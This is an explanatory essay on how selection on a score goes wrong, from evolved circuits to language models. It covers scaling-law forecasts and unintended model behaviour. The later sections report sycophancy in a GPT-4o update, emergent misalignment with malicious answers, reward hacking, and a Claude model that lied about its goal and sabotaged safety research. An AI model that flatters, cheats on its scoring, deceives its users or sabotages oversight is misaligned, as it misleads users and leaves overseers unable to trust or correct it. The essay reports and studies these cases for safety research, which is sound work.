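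Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier deck. Programs scored higher if they put less stress on the aircraft and pilot. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. They applied a force that could have torn a real aircraft apart, but it was so large that the simulator could not store the number and sometimes recorded it as zero.

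The third case is harder to fix with a better scoring rule. Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds eventually rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria switched to random inputs. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that raised their copying speed only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. He finally solved the problem by monitoring the organisms in the main environment.

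Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 that researchers had sent in, so we can't tell from the collection how often selection goes wrong. But they say the most common cause of surprises in this kind of work is probably a mismatch between the intended goal and the score. Most of the surprises only delayed the researchers, because they could look at the result, change the score and start again.

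It can also get worse as the search gets longer. Suppose that a variant's score is its true quality $q$ plus an unrelated error $e$, both following bell curves with an average of zero. The expected quality of a variant with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. If both are 1, half of any high score is luck. The best of 1,000 variants will score about 4.6 and have a quality of about 2.3, while the best of a million will score about 6.9 and have a quality of about 3.4. The score exaggerates the gain, but searching longer still helps.

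A bug in the scoring might also give one variant in 100,000 a perfect score, however badly it performs. A search through 1,000 variants has only a 1% chance of including such a variant, so the researchers will probably see nothing wrong. A search through a million will almost certainly include one, and the winner will then be no better on average than a variant picked at random. Good results from a short search are therefore weak evidence about a long one, much as a small drug trial is weak evidence about rare harms.

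### How regular are the results?

The evidence from the bacteria fits well with the idea that selection improves the scored trait in a regular way, while the means of improvement and the unscored traits are unpredictable. Some of the other evidence doesn't fit this idea.

The smooth fitness curve is an average over many mutations and several populations. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* notes that fitness in Lenski's flasks rose in steps during the first 2,000 generations, because each new mutation had a large effect. Thompson's best circuit did little more than copy its input for the first few hundred generations, and nobody could have predicted how it would progress. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* describes how researchers kept citrate-using bacteria for 2,500 generations, some with citrate as their only food. The bacteria adapted quickly in some respects,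 but several populations showed apparent declines in fitness, and many cells died.

The means can also be more regular than the citrate story suggests. All of Minnich and Hovde's citrate users arose through the same type of genetic change as in Lenski's flask. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that starving populations often evolved in similar ways, although whether a mutation was useful frequently depended on earlier ones. Experiments have given different results on how much history matters. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* found that a virus's history affected its later genes but not its later traits. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* found that history affected both in bacteria adapting to heat. Means are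 presumably easier to predict when there are few ways to improve.

The claim about unscored traits holds up best if it means that the score gives no information about them. These traits may change in a consistent direction, as cell size did in Lenski's populations, but someone has to measure them to find out. Companies could count the labour that Texas cytoplasm saved every summer, but they would have had to expose the plants to the race T fungus to learn how sensitive they were to it.

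### Why evolved enzymes do little harm

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and chemists often want one to do something that it doesn't do in nature, such as work in a solvent or at a high temperature. In directed evolution, they copy the enzyme's gene with random errors, put the copies into bacteria, and test the enzymes that the bacteria make. They then repeat the process with the genes for the best enzymes. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing this method. Like Thompson with his circuit, chemists who use it often can't explain why a particular mutation helped.

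They rarely need to, because the score is close to what they want. To get more of some chemical, they can measure how much of it the enzyme makes in the solvent and at the temperature used in the factory. Sometimes they begin with a stand-in, such as a substance that changes colour when the enzyme acts on it, and get an enzyme that works well only on the stand-in. People in the field say "you get what you screen for." But a chemist can test the best enzymes on the real substance the same week and throw out the ones that fail.

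The evolved enzyme has usually lost something. It may no longer do its original job, or may fall apart in conditions that the chemists never tested. In a factory this does little damage, since the enzyme works in a closed vessel under controlled conditions and cannot reproduce. No organism in the vessel is evolving to exploit its weaknesses, as race T did with the maize. If the enzyme fails, the company loses only the batch it was used in.

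These protections depend on where people use the enzyme. An enzyme evolved as a medicine might provoke an immune reaction that no one tested for in the laboratory, so its developers must put it through the same staged trials as any other drug.

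## Language models: forecasting performance from smaller training runs

The average fitness of Lenski's bacteria followed a simple formula, even though nobody could predict which mutations would come next. Language model developers rely heavily on similar formulas because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once. They train many small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to estimate how well a much larger model will perform.

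### Training and the loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. What it does with them depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights. Training starts with random weights and repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token.
2. The training program checks which token actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability $p$, the error is $-\ln p$.
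3. The program works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error.
4. It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

If the passage is "The cat sat on the" and the model gives "mat" a probability of 25%, the error is 1.39. At 50%, it would be 0.69. The loss is the average of these errors over a large amount of text.

Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program scores the answer, and the weights shift to make high-scoring answers more likely.

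The loss is the easiest thing about a language model to forecast, probably partly because it averages a huge number of separate predictions. But it is also a proxy, since few people want a model just to predict the next token.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the results with a scaling law:

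$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited text. The constants $A$ and $B$ set the size of these two terms, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

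The published constants were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

At that loss, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 7 ($e^{-1.94}$). Halving the second term of the loss takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about 12 times as much text.

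The team wanted the formula mainly to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size and training text, since the computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. An earlier scaling law, which Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers had been building ever larger models and training most of them on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They thought Kaplan's team had gone wrong partly by using losses measured midway through long training runs. A model does worse at that point than it would if its developers had planned for training to end there.

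To test their advice, Hoffmann's team compared Chinchilla with Gopher, which used about the same computing power but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Their formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only 0.05 worse than Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher than Gopher. Developers had spent two years building models too large for their training data because they followed an earlier formula, which described the loss quite well within the range it was fitted to.

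### Errors in the fit

The Chinchilla formula also contained mistakes. For *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues extracted 240 data points from a graph in the original paper and refitted the formula. They noticed that Hoffmann's team had reported a margin of error so narrow that achieving it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. A member of Hoffmann's team confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The original paper had also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the third term by about 13% for a typical amount of text.

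| | Published constants | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that no amount of scaling removes ($E$) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best number of training tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The published and corrected fits predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but unlimited scaling could reduce that loss by another 0.25 under the published fit and by only 0.16 under the corrected one. The practical advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter still held, because Hoffmann's team had used two other methods that also gave roughly that number, and they had trained Chinchilla at that ratio.

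Other scaling laws have similar problems. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) reviewed more than 50 papers and found that ordinary choices about how to train models, take measurements and fit curves can change the conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work. It says there is no known procedure that guarantees a good fit.

A formula that fits the data better doesn't always extrapolate much better. *Skaling* (2026) tested a rival to the Chinchilla formula on a large collection of training runs. The new formula roughly halved the error within the fitted range, but reduced it by only 6% far outside that range. When the researchers fitted both formulas to a different selection of the same runs, the new one reduced the error far outside the fitted range by 84%, so its advantage there depends heavily on which runs are available for fitting.

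Many developers now ignore the 20-token rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model. A company that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast the final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It used a simpler formula,

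$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where $C$ is the computing power and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. The company measured the loss on its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. The forecast was very accurate, even though it used no results from the GPT-4 run itself.

OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve small programming problems from a test called HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph shows an accurate forecast for the third-easiest group. OpenAI says its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

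The omitted problems are a serious gap. OpenAI could forecast performance only on problems that small models sometimes solved, because it needed a success rate to extrapolate. It therefore could not forecast performance on problems that only a much larger model could solve, where a warning would be most useful.

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise based on the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, so anyone simply extrapolating that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did better.

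OpenAI published no forecast for the bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10% and GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. It also withheld GPT-4's size, training data and computing power, so outsiders can't repeat the forecast it did publish.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper lists dozens of examples. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and scores jumped at 13 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

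One of their examples shows how a gap in the results can mislead experts. In a test called Word in Context, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the cause. PaLM, a later model of a similar design, did better than chance once Google scaled it to 540 billion parameters.

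In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is $p^5$:

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
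|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The first column can rise steadily while the second stays near zero and then jumps. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, a model in the top row has a 78% chance of getting none right, so a researcher might conclude it can't add at all.

Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 models more arithmetic questions and found that even the small ones did better than chance. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the improvement was smooth. They also looked at claimed jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% appeared under just two scoring methods, both of which give no partial credit. (This figure means less if most of the tests use those methods anyway.)

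If this explanation is right, the jumps are real for anyone who needs a correct sum, but researchers can forecast them. They can extrapolate the chance of getting one digit right, then raise it to the fifth power to get the chance of getting all five right. The jumps would surprise only researchers who tracked just the accuracy of whole sums.

Wei's team had already considered scoring and thought it could explain only part of the effect. The loss on six of their tasks did improve in small models whose scores were still near chance. But scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, which have no partial answers to credit.

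*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) found that multiple-choice scores can also be unpredictable because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%. If the other three options get 25%, 25% and 20%, the model picks the right answer. If they get 40%, 20% and 10%, it picks a wrong one. A forecaster therefore has to predict both the probability of the right answer and how the rest will be divided among the wrong options.

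Some jumps in performance remain even with smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability models assigned to the right answer on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. Performance still did not improve noticeably until the training loss fell below a threshold.

More recent work suggests that performance also depends on luck. Training begins with random weights, so repeating a run with a different random start produces a different model. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that on some tasks, models of the same size fell into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. The groups remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one. Larger models were more likely to succeed.

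*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) investigated why abilities emerge suddenly, using models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten random starts for each size. Abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned which earlier tokens to use for the task, and the timing varied randomly. With many runs, a researcher could estimate what share of models of a given size will acquire an ability, but a company that trains its largest model once sees only one outcome. It isn't clear how much this matters for today's leading models, which are vastly larger than those in the experiments.

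The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps. This seems right. The original claim was too broad, because several of its best examples use scores that hide gradual progress. But the reply doesn't explain why identical designs split into two groups under a continuous score.

Forecasters can do better if they start from the loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between prediction error and test scores across 31 models and 12 tests. It also mentions an attempt to forecast jumps in performance by giving small models extra training on a task, so that the jump appears in models small enough to study. Even when the correlation across models is high, results on any one task can still be surprising, and the correlation can't be used to predict which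 requests a model will get wrong.

### Reinforcement learning

The Chinchilla formula covers only the first stage of training. By 2025 companies were spending much more on reinforcement learning, and had no comparable formula for it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. (A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a chip of the kind that developers train models on.) They measured the share of new maths problems that a model solved, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

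$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate at the start, $A$ is its ceiling, $C$ is the computing power used so far, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount needed to achieve half of the possible gain. $B$ sets how steep the curve is. $A$ and $B$ are unrelated to the $A$ and $B$ in the Chinchilla formula.

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and then let the run continue to 100,000. The results stayed close to the forecast. This is a much easier test than OpenAI's, because it only doubled the amount of computation and followed the same model throughout.

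Each curve also applies to only one training method. Doing one calculation at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, and some methods that performed better early in training had lower ceilings than others. Some versions became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, so a forecast of steady improvement would have been wrong for them.

Forecasts have been less reliable for skills that the training doesn't target. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves to 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computing power used. The forecasts were good for maths but less reliable for coding and planning. The S-shaped curve and one that never levels off were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range, but one predicted the later results better for a model trained only on maths, and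 the other did so for a model trained on both maths and code.

Cheng's team trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved where the other declined. As with the bacteria, progress on the selected trait revealed little about the rest. (The next section deals with behaviour that developers did not want at all.)

Small models can also be used to forecast the performance of large ones, with some complications. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) used models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to estimate how efficiently one with 72 billion would learn. Larger models learned more from each unit of computing power, but the advantage shrank as models grew, and the 32-billion model was at first ahead of the 72-billion one with equal computing power. Meta says that reinforcement learning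 gave "smooth, predictable gains" for Muse Spark, a model it released in April 2026. Meta's graph of steady growth shows success on the training problems, which is weaker evidence than success on new ones.

The best result that anyone achieves with a given budget may be easier to forecast than a particular model's result. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to the highest scores that models reached after all their training. These scores were much more predictable than scores after only the first stage of training, and the curves had a calibration error of 2.2% on models outside the fitted data.

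### Forecasts for the whole field

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so a straight line at that rate gives about 166 for September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 167. This comparison slightly favors the forecast, because Epoch estimated the trend using data up to December 2025, four months into the forecast period. Extending the slower earlier trend from April 2024 would have given a forecast about 17 points too low.

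Progress on particular tests has been much less steady. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level maths problems. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch launched the set in July 2025. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But these changes can't account for much of the rise. Even if every correct answer to 42% of the original problems had been marked wrong, the true score in 2025 would have been only about 9%.

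Steady progress can produce a sudden rise of this kind because a test score has a minimum and a maximum. If the odds of solving a problem had grown by the same percentage every month between the two results, the score would have climbed from 20% to 80% in about six months. A forecaster whose estimate of the general trend was off by only a few months could therefore be badly wrong about the score on a given date.

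Experts have mostly guessed too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with a strong forecasting record, said in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The same experts may still be right about wider effects, such as when AI will outperform professionals at most jobs, because a model can score well on a test without being able to do the work it represents.

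METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure performance on something closer to real work by timing skilled people on a range of tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction two months later lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

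METR finds the horizon by plotting success against task length and seeing where the curve crosses 50%. This works only if the set contains enough tasks that the model fails. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026, and METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If only ten tasks were longer than that and a model had an even chance of solving each, it would solve seven or more about 17% of the time, and METR might greatly overestimate its horizon. If a model solved all ten, the curve would never fall to 50% within the data, and the horizon would depend almost entirely on the curve shape METR had assumed.

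The growth rate is uncertain too. METR's January figures imply that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a doubling time of a little over four months for a stricter version of the horizon, which requires success 80% of the time. A year of growth from 16 hours would bring the horizon to about 58 hours at the slowest of these rates, 120 at the middle one and 275 at the fastest. To measure even a 100-hour horizon directly, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person two and a half working weeks.

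## Language models: behaviour their developers did not intend

Developers can forecast a language model's loss quite accurately from smaller training runs, but they can tell little from the loss about how the model will treat its users. A model that predicts text very well may still flatter them, cheat on its tasks or give malicious advice. Developers have mostly discovered such behaviour by examining a model after training, and in one well-documented case they had already released the model to the public.

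### The flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered people excessively and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

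An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9. If feedback has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the flattering answer wins when

$$6(1-w) + 9w > 8(1-w) + 5w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Two changes to a language model's training might each add 20 percentage points to the weight given to user feedback. Neither does harm when developers test it separately, but together they bring the weight to 40%, and training then favours flattery.

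OpenAI put the update through its usual checks. The results of automated tests of maths, coding and chat generally looked good. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery, although its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

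Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. The company released it anyway because the user data was positive, and later called this the wrong decision. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. If people like flattery, testing the update on more users only makes the company more confident in it. Testing thalidomide on more adults would have failed for a similar reason, because the test did not measure harm to fetuses.

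OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and realised by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The feedback delay was very short compared with the four years doctors took to identify the harm from thalidomide. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a great many people could have talked to the faulty version in those few days. The flattery was also easier to notice than its effects. If a chatbot encourages someone to quit a job or rely on it emotionally, the harm may take months to appear, and OpenAI's accounts don't estimate how often this happened.

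OpenAI was able to roll back the faulty version because it still had the old one. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user data looked good. It published both accounts within days of the rollback, so they can't show whether later models flatter people less.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

Someone who knew that users like agreeable answers could have guessed that rewarding a model for their approval might produce flattery. It was harder to guess that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour would make it behave badly in unrelated areas too. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues first reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in February 2025.

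Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that Evans's nonprofit, Truthful AI, discovered this behaviour by accident while testing whether models could describe their own habits. After training on examples of risky choices, GPT-4o described its approach as bold, although the examples never mentioned risk. The team then trained it on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When asked for ratings out of 100, the model gave its code 15 for security and itself 40 for alignment with human values.

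The second rating made the team suspicious, so they asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it wished for. Some of the answers were malicious, including a suggestion that AI should enslave humans. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. Quanta Magazine reports a rate of 5.9% on a larger set of questions, so the rate depends heavily on what researchers ask.

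The team trained models on other data to find out what caused the effect. The results below come from Quanta Magazine and an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*.

| Training data | Misaligned answers on unrelated topics |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the flaw undisclosed | Yes |
| The same coding tasks, answered with secure code | No |
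| Insecure code that the user requested for a security class | Mostly disappeared |
| Numbers with evil associations, such as 666 | Yes |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | Much rarer on innocuous questions |

Insecure code can't be the whole cause, because the effect mostly disappeared when the user had asked for the flaws. The important difference seems to be that the assistant deceived a user who trusted it.

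This may also explain why the insecure code affected weaker models less. Evans suggests they may not understand what makes the behaviour malicious. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, showed no misalignment unless the team asked for code. In a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) said the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1. So a developer who tried this dataset on a small model first, as developers do when they forecast the loss, might have seen nothing wrong.

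The team asked some people to predict the result, and those people did not expect it. Evans calls this "a little survey" and adds that he knows of no theory that predicted the effect. This is decent evidence that researchers were surprised, though a few people guessing from a short description might miss something a careful analyst would have found.

Companies have also produced misaligned models without meaning to. They train "helpful-only" models to answer every request, including dangerous ones, so that they can measure what a model could do without safeguards. In the interview, Evans says that some of Anthropic's helpful-only models had malicious tendencies of their own, and that staff had been using the models without realising this. The public never had access to these models, but the company used them in developing later ones.

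### Why a narrow fault spreads

OpenAI soon reproduced emergent misalignment with other kinds of training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Wrong advice on each subject made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a different model.

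Wang's team then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, called features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most powerful one, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They think a model learns to imitate many characters during its first stage of training, and that training on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

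Evans gives a related explanation in terms of probability. Let $D$ be the training examples, and compare a broadly bad assistant with one that writes insecure code but is otherwise honest:

$$\frac{P(\text{broad} \mid D)}{P(\text{narrow} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{broad})}{P(D \mid \text{narrow})} \times \frac{P(\text{broad})}{P(\text{narrow})}$$

Both assistants would write the same insecure code, so the first fraction on the right is about 1 and the examples don't favour either. The result then depends on which kind of character seemed more likely beforehand. The text that models learn from has plenty of villains, but few people who sabotage code and are kind in everything else. This is only an analogy, because training doesn't literally calculate these odds. It fits the results of *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026),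 which traced such features to web documents about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the explanation based on personas. Before any harmful training, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each test question was to those of the training examples. Questions more similar to the training examples got more malicious answers after training, with an average correlation between distance and malice of −0.73. They found no such pattern when they made a model malicious by instructing it to play an evil character. Presenting the content of the examples as code instead of advice, or the other way round, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half.

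The correlation overstates how predictable the answer to a single question is, because Li's team averaged the scores of up to 20 similar questions and reported the best result from any part of the model. It also measures how well researchers can predict which questions will bring out the misalignment, which is easier than predicting that there will be any. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before the harmful training could help predict its behaviour afterwards. An effect that surprised researchers in early 2025 was at least partly predictable with the methods of 2026.

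It is less clear how easily developers can reverse the misalignment. Wang's team retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which models also seemed to recover almost at once, but most of that recovery came from a difference in length between the good and bad training answers. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could make the models misaligned, realign them and make them misaligned again. Wang's result may not have the same flaw, but one quick recovery is weak evidence that a fix will last.

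Test scores can also miss the early stages of misalignment. The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, but Wang's tests detected no misalignment until bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), an overall misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cutoff and the questions, and a low rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours.

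### Forecasts from the training data

If developers could predict misalignment by reading the training data, they could correct the data before training the model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a test of more than 5,000 such predictions. Each is a prediction of whether training a given model on a given dataset will noticeably increase one of 16 failure modes, such as deception or flattery.

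Leading language models predicted poorly when simply asked for a forecast. On a version of the test where half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Chen's team did better by dividing up the problem. One model read the dataset and rated how strongly and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. A simple formula then combined these ratings with how often that failure mode usually appears and how prone the model being trained already was to it. This method was right 69.7% of the time on models stronger than any used to fit it.

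The improvement is modest. About 22% of the cases in the original test were failures, so someone who forecast a 22% chance of failure every time would have an average squared error of $0.22 \times 0.78$, or about 0.17. Chen's method had an error of 0.134, which is about a fifth lower.

The team also used the ratings to remove suspicious examples from real training data. The resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice questions about their behaviour, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. The method can only forecast failure modes that someone has already listed.

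### Cheating on the score

Peter Krcah's simulated creatures scored well at jumping by falling over, and language models find similar shortcuts. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model rewarded for writing programs that pass a set of tests may write one that stops before the tests run, or one that contains only the expected answers.

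Reinforcement learning seems to make language models cheat more often. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related models from DeepSeek, and the one trained with reinforcement learning cheated substantially more on identical tasks. One pair of models can't rule out other explanations, but the result is what one would expect from a process that reinforces whatever scores well.

Learning to cheat can also change a model's other behaviour. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a Claude model in roughly its usual way on coding tasks, some of which the model could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding. When asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned privately that its goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful.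 When researchers let it work on real code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

Wang's team at OpenAI found a milder effect when they trained models to cheat on real coding tasks. The models deceived people and undermined oversight more often than before the training, but a developer who ran only the team's main test of misalignment would have missed this, because the models scored 0% on it.

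Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment outside the large companies with Llama 3.3, an openly available model. They made the tests for 103 coding problems incorrect, so that the model could pass them only by cheating. Only the models that learned to cheat became broadly more misaligned. One measure of misalignment was whether a model would frame a colleague for misconduct to increase its own influence.

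They then tried two remedies. The first was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. This resembles Betley's result that training on insecure code did little harm when the user had asked for it.

The second remedy was meant to work without special instructions during the later training. Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then seemed to believe this, as it defended the idea in debates and approved of its own cheating. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had received no remedy. All four runs with the documents scored worse than all five without them, which would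 happen by chance once in 126 times.

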